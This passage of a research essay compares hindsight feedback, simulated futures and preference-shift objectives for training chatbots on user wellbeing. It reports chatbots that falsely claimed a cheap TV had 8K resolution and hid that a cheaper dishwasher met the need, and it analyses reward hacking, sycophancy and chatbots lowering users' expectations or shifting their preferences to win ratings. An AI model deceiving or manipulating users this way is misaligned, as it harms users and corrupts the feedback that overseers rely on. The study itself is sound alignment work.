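The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each task, a chatbot had information about three options, including the price and eight features of each. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as both the simulated user and the world model.

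The simulated user talked to two chatbots, chose one option or none from each, and picked the service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it picked right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, it first learned something about the outcomes, such as whether a purchase met its requirement. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

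The measure of success was a utility score not used in training. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the user's requirement scores −1. Choosing an option that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest such option divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two sets had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't specify the resolution. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, and buying the $1,860 set scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. Until the television arrives, the customer appears to have saved $428 over the $1,438 set and is as pleased as one who received honest advice.

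Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility in all three tasks. The shopping chatbot based on Llama-2-7B was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the chatbot keeps generating new replies for a reward model to score. With immediate feedback, its ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its average utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, its rating was 0.41 and its utility was 0.18. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the collected comparisons without a separate reward model, lowered utility less with immediate feedback, to −0.51. This fits the idea that optimizing a misleading rating harder makes the result worse.

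The world model didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, utility after PPO was still 0.12.

The researchers then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping chatbot on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The study counted a buyer's choice to return the item as regret.

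| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that hindsight can expose false claims that people can't detect at the time. But the participants were pretending to shop. The researchers told them what they needed from the product, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. Hindsight also came only moments after the decision, since the median participant finished in just under five minutes.

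Honesty seems to have carried over somewhat to other subjects. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50. A measure of how far answers shifted to suit the user's stated preferences changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight training.

Another example shows that feedback given in hindsight can miss a false claim. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and both a $950 model and a $770 model had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. Someone who later learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain, because they don't find out that the cheaper model has adjustable racks too.

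### Simulated futures for emotional support

A problem with someone's mood or relationships has no list of features to check. *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Future-oriented Feedback for Emotional Support Conversations (RLFF-ESC), which scores supportive replies by simulating the rest of the conversation.

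At a given point in a conversation, a chatbot writes four possible replies. After each one, the chatbot and a simulated user continue for up to eight turns. A third language model, the critic, judges whether the user's problem has been solved, on a seven-level scale from −1 (significantly worse) to 1 (significantly better). The simulation stops early if the score passes a threshold. The original reply then earns

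reward = (critic's score + 1 / number of turns) / 2

The researchers turn these rewards into yes-or-no labels and train a small model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. They then train the chatbot on single replies, using that prediction as the main reward.

The formula favours quick relief. A score of 0.7 after two turns becomes 0.60, while a perfect score after eight turns becomes 0.56. If the cutoff for a "yes" label lay between 0.56 and 0.60, training would teach the chatbot that the slower, more complete solution was a failure.

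The method works by its own measure. On a collection of support conversations written by crowdworkers, a chatbot based on Qwen2.5-7B solved the simulated user's problem 41.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the best competing method and 30.8% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. On a second collection, written mostly by ChatGPT, the chatbot led the best competitor by only 2.2 percentage points. Three people with backgrounds in psychology preferred the chatbot's replies to the best competitor's in 74% of comparisons.

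They were judging replies, though, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in real users' emotions. The critic's scores agreed well with human ratings of 100 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.80), but this shows only that the critic and people rate transcripts similarly. In one published example, a simulated user who can't sleep agrees to set aside time each day for reflection and reports feeling hopeful. The critic scores the conversation 0.8 and counts the problem as solved, although the user hasn't yet tried to sleep.

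The "future" in this method is also only eight turns long, less than half of one of the Sunday conversations. Other recent work covers a similar timescale. *RLVER* (2026) uses emotion scores that simulated users produce during a conversation as the reward, and *MICA* (2026) combines immediate progress with later gains over a multi-turn support conversation. These methods account for more than the next reply, but they don't measure anyone's wellbeing months later.

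### From a television to a person's wellbeing

A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so a world model can look up the resolution without using the conversation. But the woman's wellbeing at week 26 is partly a result of the conversations, so a simulator that ignored them couldn't show which reply helped.

The mathematics of RLHS divides the simulator into a model of the world and a model of the user. The world model covers things like how long people with her experience take to find work, and it doesn't need the chatbot's messages to her as input. The user model does, because it predicts how she will react to them. The chatbot therefore can't gain by making the world model more wrong about the job market, but it can exploit errors in the user model, as it can with any simulated user. The good results with a small world model are therefore weak evidence of how accurate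 a user model would have to be.

The shopping experiments also kept the customer's requirement fixed. In a real store, a chatbot could persuade a customer that she doesn't need 8K resolution, sell her a cheaper TV and receive an excellent rating later. Her satisfaction wouldn't show whether the advice was sound or a way to get rid of old stock.

This problem arises in every conversation when the outcome is wellbeing. RLHS evaluates outcomes by preferences θ that the conversation doesn't change, but a user answering a survey at week 26 judges by the preferences and standards she has by then, θ₂₆. If θ₂₆ replaces θ in the hindsight value, the chatbot can raise that value by changing her standards, which is why lowering her expectations scored best in the earlier example. Hindsight corrects her beliefs about what happened, but it doesn't show whether she would have accepted the result at the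 start.

She also can't see the alternatives. At week 26, she may be glad she stayed in her job because she has no idea how a transfer would have gone, like the customer who never heard about the $770 dishwasher. A good simulator could show her both futures, but researchers don't seem to have validated any simulator for predicting how months of conversation change a person's wellbeing or the standards she judges it by.

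Liang and colleagues compared their simulated user with people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants each. Its preferred store always matched the majority's choice, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. A similar check for wellbeing would take months, and average accuracy could be misleading. When Kirk and colleagues compared friendlier and colder chatbots for four weeks, they found almost no average difference in emotional health. A simulator that always predicted no difference would have looked accurate in that trial but been useless for training.

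### Why MONA's developers prefer foresight

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS targets sycophancy, which they class as a single-step hack, but warn that hindsight feedback can encourage multi-step hacks. They cite their loan experiment, in which hidden cues about nationality returned when approval depended on a frozen model's decisions. They expect that using foresight and dealing with sycophancy separately will be safer for future systems more capable than people.

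Liang and colleagues' criticism of foresight applies to MONA, though they don't discuss it. They point out that a separate evaluator's belief can also depend on what the chatbot said, so a clinician may overestimate an impressive reply just as the user does.

In both the shopping and loan experiments, a model writes something, someone else makes a decision based on it, and training rewards the text if the decision turns out well. Hindsight helped the shoppers because nearly any way of leading them to the right television was acceptable. In the loan experiment, the researchers had ruled out one way of reaching the right decision, and no one could tell from the result alone that the model was using it. Hindsight feedback is therefore most useful when a good outcome is easy to recognize and how the chatbot achieved it matters little. In RLHS, the evaluator also knows what was said in the conversation,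 so she could penalize a chatbot that frightened her into a good choice, but only if she noticed that it had.

Whether hindsight feedback protects the woman with the unhappy job depends on how the chatbot tries to get a good rating. If it promises her a new job within a month, a rater who knows the outcome will see that the promise was false. But the same rater may approve if the chatbot spends ten conversations teaching her to expect less. A clinician who forecasts the effects could judge both cases the other way, believing the promise but rejecting the effort to lower her expectations.

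The researchers also have different systems in mind. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan that he was significantly more worried about multi-step hacking than about single-step hacking if future developers use long-horizon training by default. He said that over many steps, an agent can reach situations that people no longer understand, where they may trust the reward figure more than their own judgement. Someone reviewing six months of intimate conversations could face the same difficulty even with a fairly ordinary chatbot. For a single conversation about a purchase, false optimism is the more pressing problem, given the shopping results.

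### Real and simulated outcomes

Feedback based on real outcomes doesn't depend on a simulator being accurate. If the chatbot tells the woman that her savings will last a year and they run out in May, she will know it was wrong. But this feedback is a delayed wellbeing reward, so the objection from MONA's developers fully applies. People also suffer the consequences of any bad advice the chatbot gives while it is learning. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly to avoid this.

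With simulated outcomes, the objection depends on what the simulator includes. Farquhar and colleagues note that if an agent acts out the rest of its plan in a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can remove some of these incentives, because an agent gains nothing from exploiting a feature that the simulator lacks. If the simulated user's standards never change, the chatbot gets no reward for lowering them, but it also gets no penalty if it lowers real users' standards by accident.

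Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models become more accurate. That seems right for models of televisions and job markets. A more accurate model of the user has fewer errors for the chatbot to exploit, but it also reproduces more of the ways in which real people can be influenced. A developer would want the simulated user to react realistically but judge the result by standards the chatbot can't change, which real people don't have.

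In RLFF-ESC, the chatbot itself continues the simulated conversation, so a reply can earn reward for setting up the chatbot's own later replies. In the shopping task, the simulation only has to cover the customer's purchase and its result, which leaves less room for a multi-step plan. A developer training for wellbeing could similarly simulate only one decision, such as asking for a transfer. This would limit what the chatbot could gain from a long campaign, but it would miss the benefits of help that works slowly.

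### Combining the two

A developer could use hindsight to check a reply's facts and foresight to judge its influence. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that she can claim unemployment benefit if she resigns. The chatbot's reply can't change the benefit rules, so this statement resembles the one about 8K resolution. An evaluator who learns the outcome of her benefit claim can lower the reply's score if it misled her. The clinician would forecast the effect of pressing her to talk to her manager, as in MONA, and judge whether the chatbot should do so. Training would add the two scores and reinforce each reply separately.

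The factual score wouldn't reward the chatbot for changing the woman's standards, because it wouldn't include her satisfaction. But it could teach the chatbot to avoid saying anything that someone might check. The evaluator would also have to penalize important omissions, which requires knowing what the chatbot could have said.

The clinician could also read several simulated futures before she rates a reply. Seeing the simulated user ignore an impressive reply or take it badly could correct her optimism about it. She should see how each future unfolds, not just the final wellbeing score, so that she can reject a reply that raises the score by making the simulated user give up on changing anything.

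This arrangement would be less safe than unaided foresight in one respect, because a reply could again earn reward by nudging the simulated user in a way the clinician overlooked. Neither paper tests such a combination. Before training anything, a developer could ask some clinicians to rate replies with the simulated futures and others to rate the same replies without them. If the futures didn't help clinicians predict which replies improved people's functioning in a randomized trial, there would be little reason to accept the added risk.

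## Objectives that reward benefit but limit control over the user

The woman with the unhappy job fills in her survey after 26 weeks of talking to the chatbot. If the conversations have changed her standards, the developer has to decide whether the new standards should count. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a choice of which reward function should evaluate what happened. They compare eight objectives that make this choice differently, and find that every one either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use.

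Even if a single reward function takes the user's state of mind as an input, the developer must still choose whether to rate each week by her state in that week or her state at some other time.

### Six judges

Let rₜ(θ) be the rating she would give step t if she judged it in cognitive state θ. Five of the objectives add up these ratings over all the steps and differ only in which state they use:

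- Real-time reward uses her state at each step: Σ rₜ(θₜ).
- Final reward uses her state at the end, θ_H: Σ rₜ(θ_H).
- Initial reward uses her state at the start: Σ rₜ(θ₀).
- Natural shifts reward uses the states she might have been in without the system, weighted by their probability: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inactive system) rₜ(θ).
- Privileged reward uses a state θ* that the developer considers the right one: Σ rₜ(θ*).

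A sixth objective, ParetoUD, requires every self to agree. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inactive system) for every state θ she could reach

where EU_θ is the total rating she would expect when judging in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

A survey question about regret comes close to final reward, but one about the user's satisfaction with life is narrower because it covers only her situation at week 26. If she was miserable in the spring but has recovered by then, the chatbot loses no reward. Carroll and colleagues also liken ordinary RLHF to final reward, since raters compare responses after reading them, by which time a response may already have persuaded them.

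In the earlier example, lowering her expectations added two points to her report but left her functioning at 5.0. By her original standard, reassuring her scores 5.0, challenging her 6.5 and lowering her expectations 5.0. By the lowered standard, if the effects add up, the scores are 7.0, 8.5 and 7.0. Challenging her scores highest by either standard. Lowering her expectations scores highest on the survey only because she rates the first two approaches by the stricter standard and the third by the more lenient one. When standards differ only in generosity, applying almost any single standard to every approach solves the problem.

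The case is harder if her values change. Suppose that months of hearing how little work matters would lead her to value calm over ambition, so that she would resent being pushed. At the start of the conversations, she would have disliked that change. The other two approaches leave her values as they were.

| Judge | No chatbot | Reassure | Challenge | Lower expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman at the start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
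| The woman after lowered expectations | 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Final reward scores each approach by the standards of the person the user has become under it. The scores are 5.0, 6.5 and 7.0, and it selects lowering her expectations, which scores highest. Initial reward selects challenging her. Real-time reward adds up her weekly ratings, so it favours reassuring her, at least until a slower form of influence has had time to raise those ratings further.

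### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Initial reward, which scores a chatbot by the user's original preferences, gives it no incentive to make the user easier to please. But it can also prevent changes that the user would have been right to make, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. In one of their examples, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences. The policy that earns the most reward keeps showing him those theories, and would turn him back into a believer if he recovered his old views. In another, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodic retraining may not help, because a person who is locked in may express the same preferences again.

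The woman would face the same problem if she began the six months convinced that she deserved nothing better than her current job. Her initial self might then give low ratings to the questions that could change her mind.

Initial reward can also favour changing someone, with bad results. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will dislike it. Initial reward still favours making him a poet and keeping him one, because that is what he originally wanted, even though he rates every later step at −10. The reward is still based on his original ambition after he no longer has it, so this happens without anyone deceiving him or lowering his standards.

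Natural shifts reward allows for change by scoring the chatbot by the preferences the person would have developed without it. With the ratings in the table, this objective selects challenging if the woman's chance of giving up on her ambitions without the chatbot was below about 43%, reassurance if it was between 43% and 50%, and lowering expectations if it was above 50%. The more her job was already wearing her down, the more the objective favours a chatbot that does the same. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that it doesn't aim to help people become better judges than they would have become by themselves.

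With privileged reward, the developer has to decide which self is right. One tradition in philosophy appeals to an ideal observer, someone fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody can put the woman in that state and survey her, so in practice the developer uses their own view, or a clinician's, of what is good for her. Derek's case can arise here too, because getting what the privileged self wants may require turning the person into someone else.

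ParetoUD is meant to protect every self without favoring one, but in the table it selects reassurance, which a delayed reward was supposed to improve on. It rejects challenging the woman because, with lowered expectations, she would rate that at 4.5, below the 6.0 she would give to having no chatbot. It rejects lowering her expectations because at the start she rates that at 4.5, below her 5.0 for no chatbot. Challenging her is therefore ruled out by the rating of a self that challenging her would not produce.

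In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes and that the rule would probably recommend it often. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative and suggest that if only inaction passes, people should reconsider whether to build the system. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of whose preferences count.

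### When a changed preference deserves respect

The woman might stop wanting a better job because she has come to think she can't get one. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted to the options that seem open to her. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the standard example, the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished adjusting one's preferences without noticing from deliberately trying to want what one can have, and objected mainly to the first. The economist Amartya Sen used related cases to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. People who live with lasting deprivation may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment doesn't show that they have enough.

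Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adjusted preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal helps identify which ones. If no employer within reach would offer the woman anything better, wanting less from work might be sensible. If a transfer was available and the chatbot never mentioned it, her contentment depends on a false picture of her options. She gives the same answer in both cases. The two are harder to tell apart in her case than in the fox's, because the chatbot may have supplied much of her picture of what is possible.

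Deliberately shaping what people want isn't always wrong. Kanwal and Tran note that moral education and public health both do it, and that bioethicists separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology, a distinction that depends on how a preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that AI systems that learn people's moral judgements should follow legitimate changes in those judgements and might ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart, it argues, requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. A preference that someone reached by deliberating over all the information has a better claim to be followed than one they stated before taking it in.

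A wellbeing survey records how a user is doing months later, but not what led to it. To judge how the chatbot influenced her, a developer would have to read the conversations and check whether it told her the truth, whether it mentioned the alternatives, and whether she could still change her mind. Carroll and colleagues admit that their own formalism has a related gap. Its reward functions evaluate what happens, so they can't directly express a person's wishes about how her preferences should change.

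### Ignoring effects on a delicate state

Some researchers would rather remove the incentive to change a person than decide which changes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt do this by ignoring effects that pass through a delicate part of the world. It may be hard to write a reward for such a part because its possible values have no ethical ranking, or because designers can't be trusted to write down the ranking that exists. Either reason could apply to a user's standards.

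Training then scores a reply a by

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is total reward, ā is a default reply and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default. Everything else responds to the actual reply. The developer can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how the state usually develops, or by holding it where it started. The first resembles natural shifts reward and the last resembles initial reward, so the developer still has to choose a judge.

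The paper illustrates its method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. The method treats the person's position as delicate and computes rewards as if he were still on the path. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. A chatbot trained this way could adapt to a user whose sister had talked her into expecting less, but it would earn nothing for lowering her expectations itself.

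If the developer treats only the woman's standard as delicate, the method works well for her. It gives challenging her a score of 6.5 and both alternatives 5.0. But this result depends on what else the developer treats as delicate. Challenging her works by changing her beliefs and habits, so if those are delicate too, every reply scores the same.

The method also needs the delicate state to be stable, so that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this on the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as an acceptable target. Interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Six months of conversations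 about work would probably change a user's standards too, whether or not training rewarded the change. This objective gives a chatbot no incentive to lower those standards or to avoid lowering them.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

A penalty can discourage accidental changes to users' preferences as well as deliberate ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change, which they call very crude. Another is the change that random recommendations would cause, which they use to approximate having no recommender.

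Training maximizes

engagement by current preferences + ν₁ × engagement by initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement by natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. All three terms evaluate the same recommendations. The penalty is in effect a vote among three of the judges above, and a recommender that changes its users' tastes loses the support of the other two.

The researchers tested it on simulated users whose choices became more predictable in certain regions of taste, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. With all three terms weighted equally, the totals were:

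| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people things their earlier selves would not have valued. The penalty largely reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. It worked better with the long-horizon recommender, which reached a combined score of 16.05, than with a myopic one, which reached 12.90.

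Developers can't observe preferences directly, and the learned model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the recommenders correctly. With real users, nobody would know the true figure, and the researchers expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways.

A chatbot would need a different baseline, since random replies don't approximate life without a chatbot. If the woman would have kept her values without the chatbot, equal weights would favour challenging her. Challenging her leaves her values unchanged, so it scores 6.5 under each of her current, initial and natural preferences, for a total of 19.5. Lowering her expectations changes her current preferences, so it scores 7.0 under those and 4.5 under each of the other two, for a total of 16.0.

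### When changing the person is the benefit

Both methods do worse with a man who counts every ordinary working day as a failure. Suppose he rates his life at 4.0. Practical coaching would improve his functioning and raise his rating to 5.0. Helping him judge himself more gently would raise his rating to 6.5 without changing his functioning. A therapist would probably choose the second.

If his standard is delicate, the path-specific objective scores the gentler standard at 4.0, the same as doing nothing, and selects coaching. The penalized objective also selects coaching, which scores 15.0 against 6.5 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 14.5 for the gentler standard. Shrinking the penalty would help him, but it would also favor a chatbot that lowers the woman's expectations, because both changes affect the calculation in the same way, by raising a person's rating of their life without changing the life itself.

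In therapy and coaching, an objective that excludes changes to the person can therefore exclude what the user came for. Carroll and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their 2022 paper, where they say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. A stricter objective in the 2024 comparison allows only policies that leave people developing exactly as they would have without the system, which would rule out almost everything a therapist does.

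Kanwal and Tran propose a budget instead. They compare the user's expected preferences under the chatbot's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀ and call the distance at time t

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

A policy is acceptable only if the distances add up to no more than B and none exceeds a separate limit. The baseline can vary with the setting. It might be minimal intervention when the aim is to limit manipulation, but for education the paper suggests a human tutor. The paper also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

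Similarly, the baseline for a therapy chatbot could be a good human therapist. Helping the man be gentler with himself would then use little of the budget, because the therapist would have done the same, while talking the woman out of her ambitions would use more. This seems the most promising answer to the difficulty, but it requires predicting how therapy would have affected each of them, which depends on the therapist.

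The budget has two further weaknesses. It limits how far someone moves from the baseline in either direction, so a large improvement over ordinary therapy uses up as much of the budget as an equally large harm. It also compares expected states, so a developer who estimated it across all users could miss the targeting of a small group. If a chatbot lowered the standards of 2% of its users by two points, the average would move by only 0.04 points.

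Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, one of which bars a system from worsening the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would bar a chatbot from falsely telling the woman that no transfers were available, but not from lowering her expectations using only true statements. Another constraint requires that she endorse the half-year from the standpoint of her final preferences, so her final self is again a judge, but one who can only veto. The paper is a sketch and doesn't specify the distance measure, the baseline or the size of the budget.

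### Partial remedies

The simplest partial remedy is to measure something other than the user's opinion of her life. As the original example showed, a reward based on actual functioning never favours lowering expectations. But it privileges functioning over other standards. It would again favour coaching the man over giving him the help he needs, and a narrow measure such as days at work would reward keeping people in bad jobs.

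Models can estimate wellbeing from what users write, without questionnaires, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these models are only weak approximations unless properly validated. A user may have a symptom without mentioning it. The conversations also shape how users write, so a chatbot could learn to teach them the words that people who are coping use.

Another option is to ask the woman for her goals at the start. She might write that she wants to talk to her manager about her workload by spring and then decide whether to stay. If the later reward depends on whether she did, the assistant gets no reward for lowering her expectations. But as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people's goals can change a great deal over months of use, and a fixed list risks locking them into the goals they started with, such as poetry in Derek's case.

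If she can revise the list, the chatbot can score higher by steering her towards easier goals. Suppose challenging her gives a 40% chance that she reaches her original goal, while persuading her to swap it for an easier one gives a 90% chance that she reaches the new one. Training then favours the swap. The developer could have her make revisions with someone other than the chatbot, or keep scoring the original goals alongside the new ones. Neither removes the chatbot's influence on what she wants, but both reduce the reward for using it.

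The goals users set beforehand can also include changes to themselves. The man could say at the start that he wants to be less hard on himself, and the developer could then count a gentler standard as a benefit for him but not for the woman. An opt-in wellbeing mode would be a natural place to ask about such goals. Using stated goals is the only one of these remedies that distinguishes the two cases by something other than the size of the change. But it works only for people who know what they need to change, and a man who thinks his harsh standard is correct wouldn't ask for help with it.

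Limits on dependence address a different kind of influence. Researchers have developed questionnaires for compulsive use of chatbots, emotional attachment to them and behavioural dependence. A developer could train a chatbot to maximize the week-26 score while keeping dependence, as measured by these questionnaires, below a ceiling. That would discourage the chatbot from making Sunday evening the best part of the woman's week. It wouldn't change the ranking in the example, because someone can lower her expectations while hardly using the chatbot. The questionnaires also rely on self-report, and users may misjudge how dependent they are.

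The developer could instead cap L, the weight on the late reward. In the original example, a cap below 1 would stop reported wellbeing from tipping training towards lowering expectations, but training would favour reassurance instead. If the reward measured functioning, a cautious cap would also block the benefit, because training favours challenging the user only when L is above 2. Capping the survey score doesn't help either. If answers above 6.5 earn no extra reward, challenging the user and lowering expectations tie on the survey, and training favours lowering expectations because it gets more approval.

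A cap on L is more useful if the immediate score comes from a clinician. In the earlier illustration of MONA, the clinician forecast 0.2 for reassurance, 0.7 for a challenging question and 0.1 for a remark that lowers expectations. If these forecasts replace the user's weekly ratings, lowering expectations scores higher overall than challenging only when L exceeds 12. With L capped at 1, the survey can't make up for a much lower score from the clinician, though it can still decide between approaches she rates about equally. If she failed to see the harm in lowering expectations and gave it 0.68, it would have the highest overall score at any L above 0.4.
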